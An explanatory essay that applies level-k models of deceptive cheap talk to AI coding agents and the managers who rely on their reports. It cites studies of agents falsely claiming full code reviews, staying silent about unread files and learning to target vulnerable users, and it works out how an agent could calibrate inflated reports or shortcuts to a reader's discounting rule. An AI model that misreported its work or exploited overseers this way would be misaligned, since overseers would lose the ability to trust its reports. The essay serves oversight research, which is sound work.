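# Level-k models of deception applied to AI systems and their human overseers

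## The level-k model of deception and the argument for applying it to AI

Level-k models come from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually reason about one another's choices. They describe players who think only a few steps ahead. Each player starts from a naive picture of the other side, works out the best reply to it, perhaps the best reply to that reply, and stops. Economists use these models to explain how someone with something to gain can mislead others with words alone. The same question arises when a person has to decide how much to believe an AI system's reports, especially reports about its own work.

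Suppose a release manager at a company about to ship a payments service asks an AI coding agent, a program that reads files and runs commands without supervision, to review the code and recommend whether to release it. The agent reports that it reviewed the whole repository and found nothing to block the release. The manager reads the report but not the code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on this task and four others like it, comparing each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line of a file counted as reading it. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely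 claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file.

The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding, so the rates do not carry over to agent work in general. But the problem also occurs outside benchmarks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24 percent of them.

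In game theory's standard description of the manager's position, the agent is the sender, the party that knows something and sends a message about it. The manager is the receiver, who reads the message and acts on it. The manager is also the overseer, the person who evaluates or relies on the AI's output. The state, S, is what is true, which here is how thorough the review was on a scale from 1 to 5. The message, M, is how thorough the report makes the review sound, on the same scale. The action, A, is how heavily the manager relies on the review in deciding whether to ship.

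The manager does best when reliance matches thoroughness (A = S). If training has rewarded reports that people accept, the agent may act as though the best outcome were A = S + b. The bias, b, is the distance between the action the sender (the agent) wants and the action that is best for the receiver (the manager). When b = 0 they want the same action, and when b = 1 the agent wants the manager to rely on the review one point more than it deserves.

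*Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) turns this structure into a laboratory game. The receiver earns 110 − 20·|S − A|^1.4 points and the sender earns 110 − 20·|S + b − A|^1.4. The message M appears in neither formula, which is characteristic of cheap talk, where messages have no direct effect on payoffs and the receiver cannot check them.

An agent can write an inflated report as easily as an accurate one, though a manager could in principle check it against the log. Yang and colleagues point out that developers rarely follow each action, and the report often becomes their main account of what happened. As long as nobody opens the log, the report works as cheap talk. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) gives a further reason for choosing this model over the theory of persuasion, in which a sender commits to a reporting policy before learning the state. AI advisers usually speak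 after seeing the relevant facts, and they cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify.

Fully rational players with opposed interests ignore cheap talk. Crawford's *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) explains that if a message carried information, the receiver would use it to do better at the sender's expense, so the sender would do better to make the message uninformative. In equilibrium, where each side's expectations about the other are correct, nobody is fooled. When interests diverge only partly, the sender conveys some information, but only coarsely. For a state between 0 and 1 and a bias of 0.12, *Truthful AI Advisors* calculates that the most informative equilibrium has two messages, in effect "below 0.26" and "above 0.26".

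### The ladder

Deception nonetheless succeeds regularly, often between parties who know that their interests differ. Level-k models account for this by dropping the assumption that players' expectations are correct. A level-k player understands the game and chooses the best action given its belief about the other side, but that belief comes from a short chain of reasoning and may be wrong. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that such models often predict the choices of people playing a game for the first time better than equilibrium does.

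The chain starts at level 0 (L0). An L0 sender tells the truth (M = S), and an L0 receiver is credulous, meaning it believes every message (A = M).

An L1 sender expects a credulous receiver, who will do whatever the message indicates. The sender wants A = S + b, so its best message is M = S + b. An L1 receiver expects this inflation and removes it by choosing A = M − b. This is a discounting receiver, who subtracts b from every message whatever the sender's real strategy.

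An L2 sender expects the receiver to subtract b, so it says M = S + 2b so that the receiver chooses S + b. An L2 receiver responds to this sender with A = M − 2b. In general, a level-k sender expects the receiver to subtract (k − 1)b and says S + kb, which leaves S + b after the subtraction.

| Level | Sender says | Receiver chooses | Message when S = 2 and b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | M = S | A = M | 2 |
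| 1 | M = S + b | A = M − b | 3 |
| 2 | M = S + 2b | A = M − 2b | 4 |
| k | M = S + kb | A = M − kb | 2 + k, up to the top of the scale |

The formulas don't account for the ends of the scale. On a five-point scale with a bias of 2, an L1 sender says 5 when the state is 3, 4 or 5. A receiver who hears 5 cannot recover the state by subtraction, even with a full understanding of the sender's strategy.

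The model begins with truth and belief, whereas players in other level-k models usually begin by imagining an opponent who picks at random. Crawford argues that people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first work out what it literally says and only then consider why the speaker said it. This starting point affects every higher level. An L2 sender exaggerates by a fixed amount, so the message still rises and falls with the truth, and a receiver who discounts by a fixed amount still lets the message influence the decision. Research on AI deception sometimes assumes a similar listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models a naive listener who takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, which for small ε is very nearly an L0 receiver. This listener is a modelling assumption and not evidence of how real overseers read.

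A higher level does not always give the sender a better result. If a sender at level k meets a receiver at level j, the receiver's action is A = S + (k − j)b, so the sender achieves its target exactly only when k − j, its relative depth, is 1. Suppose the review deserves a 1, the bias is 1, and the manager is credulous. An L1 agent says 2 and achieves its target. An L4 agent says 5, the manager fully relies on the review, and the result overshoots the agent's target by 3. Under the payoffs that Wang and colleagues used, the L4 sender earns about 17 points, whereas telling the truth would have earned it 90.

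A Sophisticated player knows how common each level is among the players on the other side and responds best to that mix, which makes it different from a player with a very high k. A Sophisticated sender facing receivers who believe its messages inflates by b, just as an L1 sender does, but it behaves like an L2 sender when receivers discount by one step. In Crawford's 2003 model, which mixes level-k and Sophisticated players on both sides, even a Sophisticated receiver can be deceived.

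### Lies, deceptions and honest errors

Everyday language would call any inflated report deceptive. The economist Joel Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, keeps two ideas apart. A lie is a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. To identify one, an observer needs to know what the words mean and what the sender believes, and nothing about the audience. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with beliefs further from the truth than some other available message would have. Formally, message m is deceptive when the beliefs it produces are a mixture of the beliefs that another message n would produce and beliefs that give the truth no weight at all:

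μ(· | m) = p·μ(· | n) + (1 − p)·ρ, with p < 1 and ρ(true state) = 0,

where n leaves the truth some positive probability. The beliefs in this formula are the ones the sender expects the message to produce. So deception, on Sobel's account, requires the sender to have a model of how the audience interprets what it hears.

The ladder shows that lying and deception can occur separately. If an L1 agent reports a review worth 2 as a 3, a manager who discounts by 1 arrives at 2, so the agent has lied without deceiving anyone. Sobel calls this kind of fully anticipated exaggeration puffery, and letters of recommendation are a familiar case. If the review deserves a 3 and the agent reports 3, the same manager arrives at 2, whereas a false report of 4 would have led the manager to 3. The true report is deceptive if the agent knows about the discount.

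A model can also deceive by saying nothing. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6, a model from Elon Musk's AI company, left files unread in 82 of 100 runs. It falsely claimed full coverage in 8 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in 54. A reader who takes silence to mean that the job is done would be misled in those 54 runs, even though the model made no false statement about coverage.

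An honest error is another separate case. When the sender has only partial information, Sobel compares the message with what the sender observed, so a false report that matches the sender's information is not a lie. Yang and colleagues describe a session in which an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. The agent found the mistake only after the user objected and a first attempt at repair failed, which looks much more like confusion than a lie.

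OverclaimBench, the test suite that Smyth and colleagues built, counts a report as an overclaim when the agent's own record contradicts it, without inferring belief or intent. That makes the measure reliable, but a contradiction does not establish that the system represented its claim as false, still less that it had a model of the reader. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this distinction on two families of openly available models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism that would make it deceptive. Other experiments gave direct evidence that what the recipient knows can causally affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer. The output alone therefore does not show whether a deceptive mechanism produced it.

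For the person relying on the report, the direction of the errors matters at least as much as their origin. Errors that all favour acceptance mislead a credulous reader just as a bias would, even if every one is honest, whereas errors spread evenly in both directions only make the report noisy. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, provides limited evidence of one-sided errors. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

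### The argument in five premises

Level-k theory grew out of games between people. Applying it to AI systems and their overseers takes an argument with five premises:

1. Overseers respond to AI output by shallow rules. They take it at face value, or they discount it by a fixed amount.
2. The AI's behaviour lies one step beyond the rule that the overseer uses.
3. The AI can find out which rule it faces.
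4. When the AI's aim departs from the overseer's, its messages exploit the rule.
5. Nothing in the setting corrects the overseer in time.

If all five premises hold, the overseer keeps erring in a predictable direction, by roughly the size of the bias. The argument does not require the AI to reason through the levels. Behaviour that matches a level without such reasoning has as-if depth, and training could produce it by rewarding whatever amount of exaggeration human raters tended to accept. The word "aim" in the fourth premise can mean the outcome that training has favoured, not only a conscious goal.

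Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 are empirical claims about how people read, how AI systems behave, what those systems can learn about their readers, and what checks apply to the work. Premise 4 is partly mathematical. If the sender has a bias and correctly estimates the receiver's rule, the model implies that the sender's best message exploits that rule. Whether a particular AI system has such a bias and acts on it is an empirical question.

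The argument fails wherever one of its premises fails, and each can fail in an ordinary way. A release manager who opens the log and counts the files is not following a shallow rule. An agent that exaggerates by one step gains nothing if the manager already subtracts one step. An agent that cannot tell believers from sceptics will exaggerate too much for some readers and too little for others. Some agents disclose what they left undone, as happened in 19.6 percent of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues recorded. And sometimes the user soon discovers the problem anyway. One user in the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied restarted a server after an agent had announced a database repair, and immediately met the same errors. But a flaw in a payments service might go unnoticed until customers' money had gone missing.

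## How a sender exploits receivers who believe or discount by rule

A manager who catches a few inflated reports will probably start discounting what the agent reports. This moves the manager from level 0 to level 1, and it works as long as the agent keeps inflating by the same amount. If the agent adjusts to the discount, the manager does no better than one who believes every report.

As on the ladder, a sender at level m and a receiver at level j together produce the action

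A = S + (m − j)b.

The receiver's action depends only on the difference between the sender's level and the receiver's. A level-1 sender facing a believer leads to the same decision as a level-7 sender facing a level-6 receiver. To predict the decision, one must therefore know how many steps deep both the AI system and its overseer reason.

Suppose each side loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the action that side wants. The receiver wants S, so it loses (m − j)²b². The sender wants S + b, so it loses (m − j − 1)²b².

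| Relative depth, m − j | Action | Receiver loses | Sender loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | S − b | b² | 4b² |
| 0 | S | 0 | b² |
| 1 | S + b | b² | 0 |
| 2 | S + 2b | 4b² | b² |

Against a receiver at level j, the sender loses nothing when m = j + 1, and the receiver loses b², whatever j is. If the agent knows how much the manager subtracts, the manager relies on the review exactly b too much, whether the manager subtracts nothing, one point or three points. A sender that goes further overshoots its own target, and Crawford (2005) warns in *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* that too much sophistication can be as bad as too little.

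The agent can also exploit a discount that isn't a multiple of b. If the manager subtracts a fixed amount d, the agent says S + b + d. If the manager halves every score, the agent says 2(S + b). As long as the rule rises steadily with the message and has no ceiling, a sender who knows it can work backwards to the message that produces the action it wants. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender who knows and exploits the rule used by naive receivers, who may believe a message outright or apply a more cautious rule.

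The message S + (j + 1)b identifies the state exactly, so the exploited receiver could be right every time by subtracting one more b. But a sender that noticed the change would add another b, and on a scale with no upper limit the two could keep adjusting forever. Whichever side adjusts last gets what it wants. So the manager needs to know whether the agent, or the training that shapes it, responds to discounting at all. If neither does, a discount of the right size solves the problem.

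The result also depends on talk being cheap. Kartik and colleagues consider senders for whom misreporting is costly, because of legal penalties, the effort of fabrication or moral scruples. Add a cost of c(M − S)² to the sender's squared loss, and a short calculation shows that a receiver who subtracts d ends up off by

(b − cd)/(1 + c).

A believer (d = 0) is off by b/(1 + c). A larger discount now reduces the error, because the sender has to tell a bigger lie to offset the discount and incurs a larger penalty. When c = 1, subtracting b removes the error completely. A fixed discount can therefore help even against an agent that anticipates it, if the agent's training penalises false statements according to their size, but it fails against an agent that can inflate without penalty.

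### Where the scale runs out

Most scores have a maximum, and near it the sender may be unable to report as high a score as it would like. The payoffs from Wang and colleagues' laboratory game illustrate this. Each side's payoff falls from 110 points as the action moves away from what that side wanted.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the bias is 1. If the review deserves a 2, the agent reports 3 to a manager who believes it and 4 to a manager who subtracts one point. Both managers choose 3 and earn 90 points, instead of the 110 they would have earned by choosing 2. The agent earns the full 110 from each.

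If the review deserves a 4, the agent says 5, and the believer chooses 5 and earns 90. To get the same result from the manager who subtracts one point, the agent would have to say 6, but the scale stops at 5. It says 5 instead, and the manager correctly chooses 4. But the agent also says 5 when the review deserves a 5, so the same manager rates an excellent review too low.

| State | Believer hears and chooses | Believer earns | Subtract-one manager hears | Chooses | Earns |
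|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90 | 3 | 2 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 4 | 3 | 90 |
| 3 | 4 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 90 |
| 4 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 4 | 110 |
| 5 | 5 | 110 | 5 | 4 | 90 |

If the five states are equally likely, both managers average 94 points. The agent averages 106 with the manager who believes and 95.4 with the manager who discounts, so discounting lowers the agent's payoff without raising the manager's.

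A manager who ignored the reports and always chose 3 would average 80.9, well below what the exploited believer earns. Wang and colleagues calculate that even the most informative equilibrium earns the receiver only 91.4. The manager can still learn a good deal about the review from a predictable lie of one point, but much of that information is lost in equilibrium play.

A larger bias reverses the comparison. At b = 2 the exploited believer averages 74.3 and would do better to ignore the reports. A manager who subtracts two points leads the agent to report 5 in every state, so the manager always chooses 3 and earns 80.9, the same as from ignoring the reports.

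The top of the scale also limits how far reports can be inflated. At b = 1, a level-2 sender reports 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 in the five states, so a 5 could mean any state from 3 upwards. A level-3 sender reports 4 in the lowest state and 5 in all the others, and further steps of reasoning change nothing. At b = 2, the level-3 sender reports 5 in every state. Who gains from an inflated report depends on the players' relative depth of reasoning, but on a bounded scale their absolute levels matter too, because each extra round of inflation and discounting leaves less information in the reports. An overseer who finds nearly every score at the top of the scale may be seeing the end result of this process.

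### One message for a mixed audience

A single report often goes to several people who read it differently. The level-k ladder pairs one sender with one receiver, but it extends easily to this case. The calculation below is one such extension, not a published result.

Let a share q of the readers believe every message, and let the rest subtract b. Ignore the ends of the scale. The agent would like to tell the believers S + b and the discounters S + 2b, but it has to send everyone the same message. If it says S + xb, its average loss is

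q(x − 1)²b² + (1 − q)(x − 2)²b²,

which is smallest at x = 2 − q. The best common message is therefore M = S + (2 − q)b, an average of the two messages it would have liked to send, weighted by the size of each group.

Believers then lose (2 − q)²b² and discounters lose (1 − q)²b². In an evenly divided audience, the agent inflates by 1.5b, so believers lose 2.25b² and discounters lose 0.25b². A fixed discount helps here because the believers in the audience keep the agent from inflating as much as it otherwise would. The discounters' presence leaves believers worse off, since the agent exaggerates more than it would to believers alone.

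Suppose the agent can tell believers from discounters and writes a separate report for each reader. It says S + b to believers and S + 2b to discounters, and every reader loses b². The agent's average loss falls from q(1 − q)b² to zero. This gain is largest when the audience is evenly divided, at 0.25b². In that case, tailoring raises the discounters' loss from 0.25b² to b², but it leaves believers better off and lowers the average loss across all readers from 1.25b² to b².

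Training can produce this kind of tailoring. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, and behaved appropriately with the rest.

The gain from tailoring depends on what the agent is after. If it cares only about the average reliance across the company, the common message already hits its target exactly, and separate reports add nothing. (Overseers who decide by majority vote would need different arithmetic again.)

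Kartik and colleagues study a sender that cares about the average response, with financial analysts addressing a market as their main example. Some of their receivers are believers. The others don't follow a fixed rule but know the sender's strategy and recover the true state S from the message. Since these strategic receivers undo any inflation, the sender can raise the average by b only by misleading the believers, a share q of the audience, by b/q each. Its equilibrium message is therefore S + b/q.

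The believers' losses depend heavily on who else is listening:

| Share of believers | Believer's loss if the others subtract b | Believer's loss if the others decode the message |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.21b² | 1.23b² |
| 50% | 2.25b² | 4b² |
| 10% | 3.61b² | 100b² |

A believer never loses more than 4b² when the others follow a fixed rule, but if the others decode, the loss grows without limit as believers become a smaller share of the audience. A naive reader who subtracts b fares no better than a believer in this setting. If such readers replace the believers in Kartik and colleagues' formula, the message rises by b and their error stays at b/q.

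In practice the scale limits how high a message can go. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, analyze the case where the state lies between 0 and some maximum U, and the receiver is a believer with probability q. For low states the sender still says S + b/q, and a strategic receiver can recover the state exactly. For high states that message would exceed U, so the sender instead uses a few coarse messages that each cover a range of states. An equilibrium of this form requires, at a minimum, that b/U be less than q.

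On a 100-point scale with a bias of 5, for example, the sender inflates by 10 points when half the receivers are believers and by 50 points when a tenth are. Exact reporting has to stop at or below 90 in the first case and 50 in the second. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that teaching naive receivers to be wary can reduce how much information gets through, whereas reducing the sender's bias increases it.

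Kartik and colleagues similarly argue for requiring banks to separate research from investment banking, which would protect naive investors and leave sophisticated ones unaffected. The equivalent for AI agents would be to stop rewarding them when people accept their reports. Under these models, that is a safer remedy than telling managers to be more suspicious, although an individual manager who learns to decode the reports does avoid being deceived.

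### When some players know the mix

In the calculation with believers and discounters, only the sender knew how common each kind of reader was. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2001; final version 2003) allows for players on both sides who know the mix. Its model replaces the states and scores with a choice between two options, and the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

Crawford built the model around the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies faked preparations to land at Calais, which helped them surprise the Germans in Normandy, though a surprise landing at Calais would have been more valuable. The same structure fits an agent that will take a shortcut in one of two software modules, payments or logging, when its manager has time to inspect only one. Before starting, the agent tells the manager which module will need the closer look. It then chooses where to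 take the shortcut, and the manager chooses which module to inspect without seeing the agent's choice. If a shortcut in the payments module goes undetected, the agent gains *a* and the manager loses *a*, where *a* is greater than 1. For the logging module, the gain and loss are both 1.

| | Manager inspects logging | Manager inspects payments |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in payments | Agent +a, manager −a | 0, 0 |
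| Shortcut in logging | 0, 0 | Agent +1, manager −1 |

If everyone were fully rational and expected everyone else to be, the message would carry no information. The agent would take the shortcut in payments with probability 1/(1 + a), the manager would inspect payments with probability a/(1 + a), and the agent would gain a/(1 + a) on average. With a = 1.4, the value Crawford uses for illustration, the agent's average gain would be 0.58.

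Crawford calls players who take a fixed number of reasoning steps Mortal. With only two options, discounting a message means doing the opposite of what it suggests. A level-1 sender lies to a believer, a level-1 receiver inverts the lie, a level-2 sender tells the truth to an inverter, and a level-2 receiver believes it. Because behavior alternates from one level to the next, Crawford sorts Mortal senders into Liars and Truthtellers, and Mortal receivers into Believers and Inverters. Both kinds of Mortal sender take the shortcut in payments, where the prize is larger. The Liar says "logging", while the Truthteller says "payments", typically because it expects the manager to look elsewhere.

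Sophisticated players know the mix of types but can't tell which type they are facing. Among the managers, the shares of Believers, Inverters and Sophisticated players are rb, ri and rs. Among the agents, the shares of Liars, Truthtellers and Sophisticated players are sl, st and ss. We assume, as Crawford mostly does, that Believers outnumber Inverters.

When Sophisticated players are rare, a Sophisticated manager reasons that nearly every agent takes the shortcut in payments, and inspects payments whatever the message. A Sophisticated agent foresees this and aims its message at the most common kind of Mortal manager, the Believer. It has two ways to do so:

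- Say "logging" and take the shortcut in payments. This fools only the Believers and earns a·rb.
- Say "payments" and take the shortcut in logging. This fools the Believers for a smaller prize, but also gets past the Sophisticated managers, who are inspecting payments anyway. It earns rb + rs.

The second plan is better when a·rb + ri < 1. The Sophisticated manager accepts it as long as ss < a·st, because the risk of missing a Truthteller's shortcut in payments then outweighs the risk of missing a Sophisticated agent's shortcut in logging. In Crawford's illustration, with three Believers for every Inverter and three Liars for every Truthteller, the second plan is an equilibrium when Believers make up less than 58 percent of receivers and Sophisticated players less than 26 percent of senders.

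When Sophisticated players are common on both sides, they randomise. After the message "payments", for example, all the Inverters inspect logging, and Sophisticated managers do so just often enough to bring the total share inspecting logging to 1/(1 + a). Sophisticated agents offset the Mortal agents' choices in the same way. Neither message then gives either side a chance to exploit the other, and everyone does as well as in the game without messages.

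Crawford's conditions for this are rb < 1/(1 + a) and ss > a·st. The second condition ensures there are enough Sophisticated agents to balance the Truthtellers. Balancing the Liars as well requires more Sophisticated agents, at least a/(1 + a) of all senders, or 58 percent when a = 1.4.

| | Sophisticated players common | Rare, agent takes the smaller prize | Rare, agent takes the larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
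| Sophisticated agent gains | a/(1 + a) | rb + rs | a·rb |
| Believer loses | a/(1 + a) | a·sl + ss | a(sl + ss) |
| Inverter loses | a/(1 + a) | a·st | a·st |
| Sophisticated manager loses | a/(1 + a) | ss | 0 |

In one example, 54 percent of managers are Believers, 18 percent are Inverters and 28 percent are Sophisticated. Of the agents they face, 60 percent are Liars, 20 percent are Truthtellers and 20 percent are Sophisticated. When a = 1.4, this mix leads to the smaller prize. Believers lose 1.04 on average, Inverters 0.28 and Sophisticated managers 0.20.

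The Inverters' rule is as crude as the Believers', but they do much better, only because there are fewer of them and Sophisticated agents target the majority. Sophisticated managers inspect the wrong module whenever they meet a Sophisticated agent. Crawford and colleagues describe this as an unavoidable downside of exploiting the mistakes of the far more numerous Mortal senders. The deception is mild because these managers know the odds and lose far less than the 0.58 they would lose if nobody responded to messages.

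Crawford's 2019 lecture and the 2001 conditions disagree about the last column of the table. In the lecture, Crawford stated that there is never a sensible equilibrium in which Sophisticated senders try for the larger prize. The 2001 conditions allow one when a·rb + ri > 1, and the arithmetic supports them. With 66 percent Believers, 22 percent Inverters and 12 percent Sophisticated managers, the agent earns 0.92 by going for the larger prize and 0.78 by going for the smaller one. When the agent goes for the larger prize, Sophisticated managers lose nothing, because they inspect the right module. The agent deceives them only when there are enough of them to make the smaller prize the better choice. With three Believers to every Inverter and a = 1.4, they must make up more than 23 percent of the pool.

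Crawford and colleagues think the regime with few Sophisticated players is perhaps more plausible. Such players are rare in experiments, though presumably more common outside them. For a pool of overseers, this regime means that the most common way of reading reports is also the most dangerous, and that having a few experts in the pool does not protect the others. In the other regime the experts do protect the Believers, who lose only 0.58. Kartik and colleagues found the opposite, that the presence of experts made believers worse off. In their model, strategic receivers decode the message and leave the sender free to exploit the believers, whereas in Crawford's game they choose actions that cancel out the Believers' response.

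Crawford draws each sender from a varied population, but the managers at one company may all be dealing with the same AI model. If that model is Sophisticated (ss = 1), the game's solution has a single threshold. When Believers make up more than 1/(1 + a) of the managers, or 42 percent at a = 1.4, the agent always says "logging" and takes the shortcut in payments. Each Believer loses 1.4 every time, and the other managers lose nothing. Below 42 percent, the agent has to randomise, and every manager loses 0.58 on average. Training some managers to think about the agent's strategy would therefore not help the remaining Believers until the share of Believers fell below the threshold, which would cut their losses by more than half.

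This protection works only if the agent does not know which type of manager it is dealing with. An agent that could tell the types apart would lie to Believers and tell the truth to Inverters. Both types would then lose 1.4 every time, no matter how many of their colleagues were Sophisticated.

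## How people read messages from interested senders and from AI

The argument's first premise is that overseers read an AI's reports by a shallow rule, either believing them or subtracting a fixed amount. Economists have tested the same idea in laboratory games between people. The researchers know the true state and the sender's bias in every round, so they can measure exactly how far each reader was misled.

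### Readers who know the motive

Wang and colleagues ran their five-state game with students at Caltech. The bias was 0, 1 or 2 and changed from round to round, but the receiver always knew it. In the main version, 36 students played 45 rounds each, changing partners between rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran the game again with 118 students at National Taiwan University in Taipei, who played 20 rounds.

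The correlations below measure how closely actions followed messages. A value of 1 means they moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated. The last column gives the average payoff from choosing 3 whatever the message.

| Bias | Correlation, Caltech | Correlation, Taipei | Receivers earned, Caltech | Receivers earned, Taipei | Always choosing 3 earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 101.3 | 109.1 | 80.9 |
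| 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 86.9 | 88.7 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 80.9 |

Knowing about the conflict made a large difference to how receivers treated messages. With no bias, receivers in Taipei did exactly what the message indicated in 241 of 245 rounds. They relied on messages less as the bias grew, but never stopped entirely. At a bias of 1, they earned six to eight points more than they would have by ignoring the sender. At a bias of 2, they would have done as well or slightly better by choosing 3 every time.

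Economists call this pattern overcommunication. Messages carry more information than equilibrium allows, and receivers give them more weight. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found it in an earlier version of the game with five states and nine possible actions, where a message could name several states at once. Receivers relied on messages more than even the most informative equilibrium permits, but average payoffs were very close to that equilibrium, so the extra reliance did not lower their payoffs much on average.

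The students at Caltech and in Taipei had a harder task than the manager in the earlier calculations, partly because they faced many kinds of sender. A believer who meets only level-1 senders averages 94 points at a bias of 1, more than the 87 to 89 that the students earned. In the main Caltech version, Wang and colleagues classified one of 17 senders as level 0, four as level 1, three as level 2, four as Sophisticated and four as equilibrium players. The remaining sender fitted no type. (The percentages they report, 18, 25, 25, 14 and 18, appear to include twelve more senders who kept the same partner throughout.) In Taipei, Hsieh and Wang classified 14 percent of senders as level 0, 39 percent as level 1 and 47 percent as level 2, without trying to separate the highest types.

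With a mix like this, a receiver can't decode every message by subtracting the same amount. At a bias of 1, if the message is 4, the true state is 4 if the sender is level-0, 3 if level-1 and 2 if level-2.

### Belief or a fixed discount

Those levels describe senders, but the premise is about receivers. The best evidence on receivers' rules comes from a second game that Hsieh and Wang ran with the same students. It had only three states, three messages and three actions, and the bias was usually 1. Their appendix reports how often each action followed each message over 1,542 rounds with that bias, which allows a direct comparison of the rules.

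| Message | Receiver chose 1 | Receiver chose 2 | Receiver chose 3 | Average true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 29% | 2% | 1.61 |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 2% | 1.66 |
| 3 | 15% | 67% | 18% | 2.09 |

Only 18 percent of receivers took a message of 3, the highest, at face value. Another 67 percent chose 2, as someone who subtracts one point would. After a message of 1, just 29 percent chose 2, whereas receivers who ignored messages and picked the middle of the scale would choose 2 equally often after either message. Subtracting one point fits the whole table better than believing or ignoring the messages.

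The responses to a message of 2 suggest that some of this discounting was mechanical. Hsieh and Wang calculated that, given how their senders actually behaved, the best reply to a 2 was to choose 2, but most receivers discounted the message and chose 1.

Over all the rounds, receivers' actions averaged 1.86 and the true state averaged 1.96, so receivers erred slightly low. A receiver who believed a level-1 sender on the same scale would have erred high by two thirds of a point on average. The short scale helped receivers who discounted messages. If a receiver subtracts one, the sender does best to say 3 every time. The receiver then chooses 2 every time, which is right on average, but learns nothing about the particular case.

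In the five-state game, the same rule looks much more intelligent, though whether a fixed discount is a mistake depends on who is sending the messages. At a bias of 1, the best replies to the Taipei senders' messages from 1 to 5 were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is what subtracting one produces, so an observer could not have told a shallow discounter from a Sophisticated receiver. At Caltech the best replies were 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4, so a reader who subtracted one from a message of 4 replied 3 when the best reply was 2.

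The Taipei receivers' earnings changed little with practice within a session. At a bias of 1, they earned an average of 89.2 points in the first ten rounds of the five-state game and 88.2 in the last ten. At a bias of 2, their average rose from 76.7 to 80.1, which is still no more than they could have earned by ignoring the messages.

AI agents usually report in prose, and a numeric scale may itself lead senders to exaggerate. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested this by letting senders write text. Exaggeration and overcommunication persisted. Text made the exchange more efficient overall, but senders benefited more than receivers.

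### Evidence beyond the message

Receivers at Caltech could have done far better if they had known where senders were looking. Wang and colleagues tracked the eyes of some senders, who studied a table of payoffs with one row for each state. These senders looked about five times as long at the row for the true state as at any other row. The researchers used part of the data to build a statistical model that predicted the state from the message and the rows the sender had looked at longest, then tested it on the remaining rounds.

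If receivers had acted on the model's predictions, their average earnings would have risen from 87.5 to 101.7 points (16 percent) at a bias of 1 and from 80.9 to 98.0 points (21 percent) at a bias of 2. Their share of wrong choices would have fallen by about half, from 58.5 to 28.9 percent at a bias of 1 and from 77.9 to 37.9 percent at a bias of 2.

These gains measure how much a reader can learn from traces of the sender's work that the message leaves out. They do not measure how badly the receivers reasoned, because the receivers never saw the eye-tracking data. For an overseer, the closest equivalent to that data is the log of what an agent opened and ran. Wang and colleagues warn that senders who knew someone was watching their eyes could look at the wrong row on purpose, and the same concern applies to logs.

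*Leave a trace* (Teo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how people handle evidence that someone may have planted. In the task, one of two flatmates takes a snack from the fridge and drops crumbs on the way back to their room. A level-1 suspect walks the shortest route, and a level-1 detective assumes this and blames the flatmate whose shortest route passes the crumbs. A level-2 suspect takes a detour to drop crumbs where they will incriminate the other flatmate, and a level-2 detective allows for that possibility.

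In the first experiment, 100 people drew routes through nine apartments. Half were fetching a snack, and the other half were stealing one and wanted to avoid blame. The two groups' routes to the fridge were similar in length, but the thieves' routes back were about two tiles longer than the other group's. People easily planned a simple deception against an observer who took the evidence at face value.

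In the second experiment, another 100 people played the detective. They first played six rounds as suspects, so the half who would later judge thieves had practised the deception. They then saw crumbs and two possible culprits, and gave their judgement on a slider from certainty about one flatmate to certainty about the other. Detectives who knew that the culprit was trying to avoid blame gave answers about 10 points closer to "uncertain" than detectives who thought that someone had just fetched a snack.

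Growing less certain is a sensible response, and the full level-2 model also predicts it. But a much simpler rule, based only on each suspect's distance from the fridge and the crumbs, matched these detectives' answers better than the level-2 model. Teo and colleagues conclude that people are good at planning deception but may struggle to reason about it, though they note that several explanations fit the detectives' answers.

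A warning that the agent has a motive to exaggerate may affect the release manager in the same way. It can make the manager less sure of the report without helping them work out what the review was worth.

### Dislike of lying, trust and shallow reasoning

Level-k reasoning is one of several possible explanations for overcommunication. Senders might exaggerate less than theory predicts because they dislike lying or care about the other player. Receivers might believe messages more than theory predicts because they trust people. The first would make messages more informative and the second would make them more influential, even if everyone could reason to any depth.

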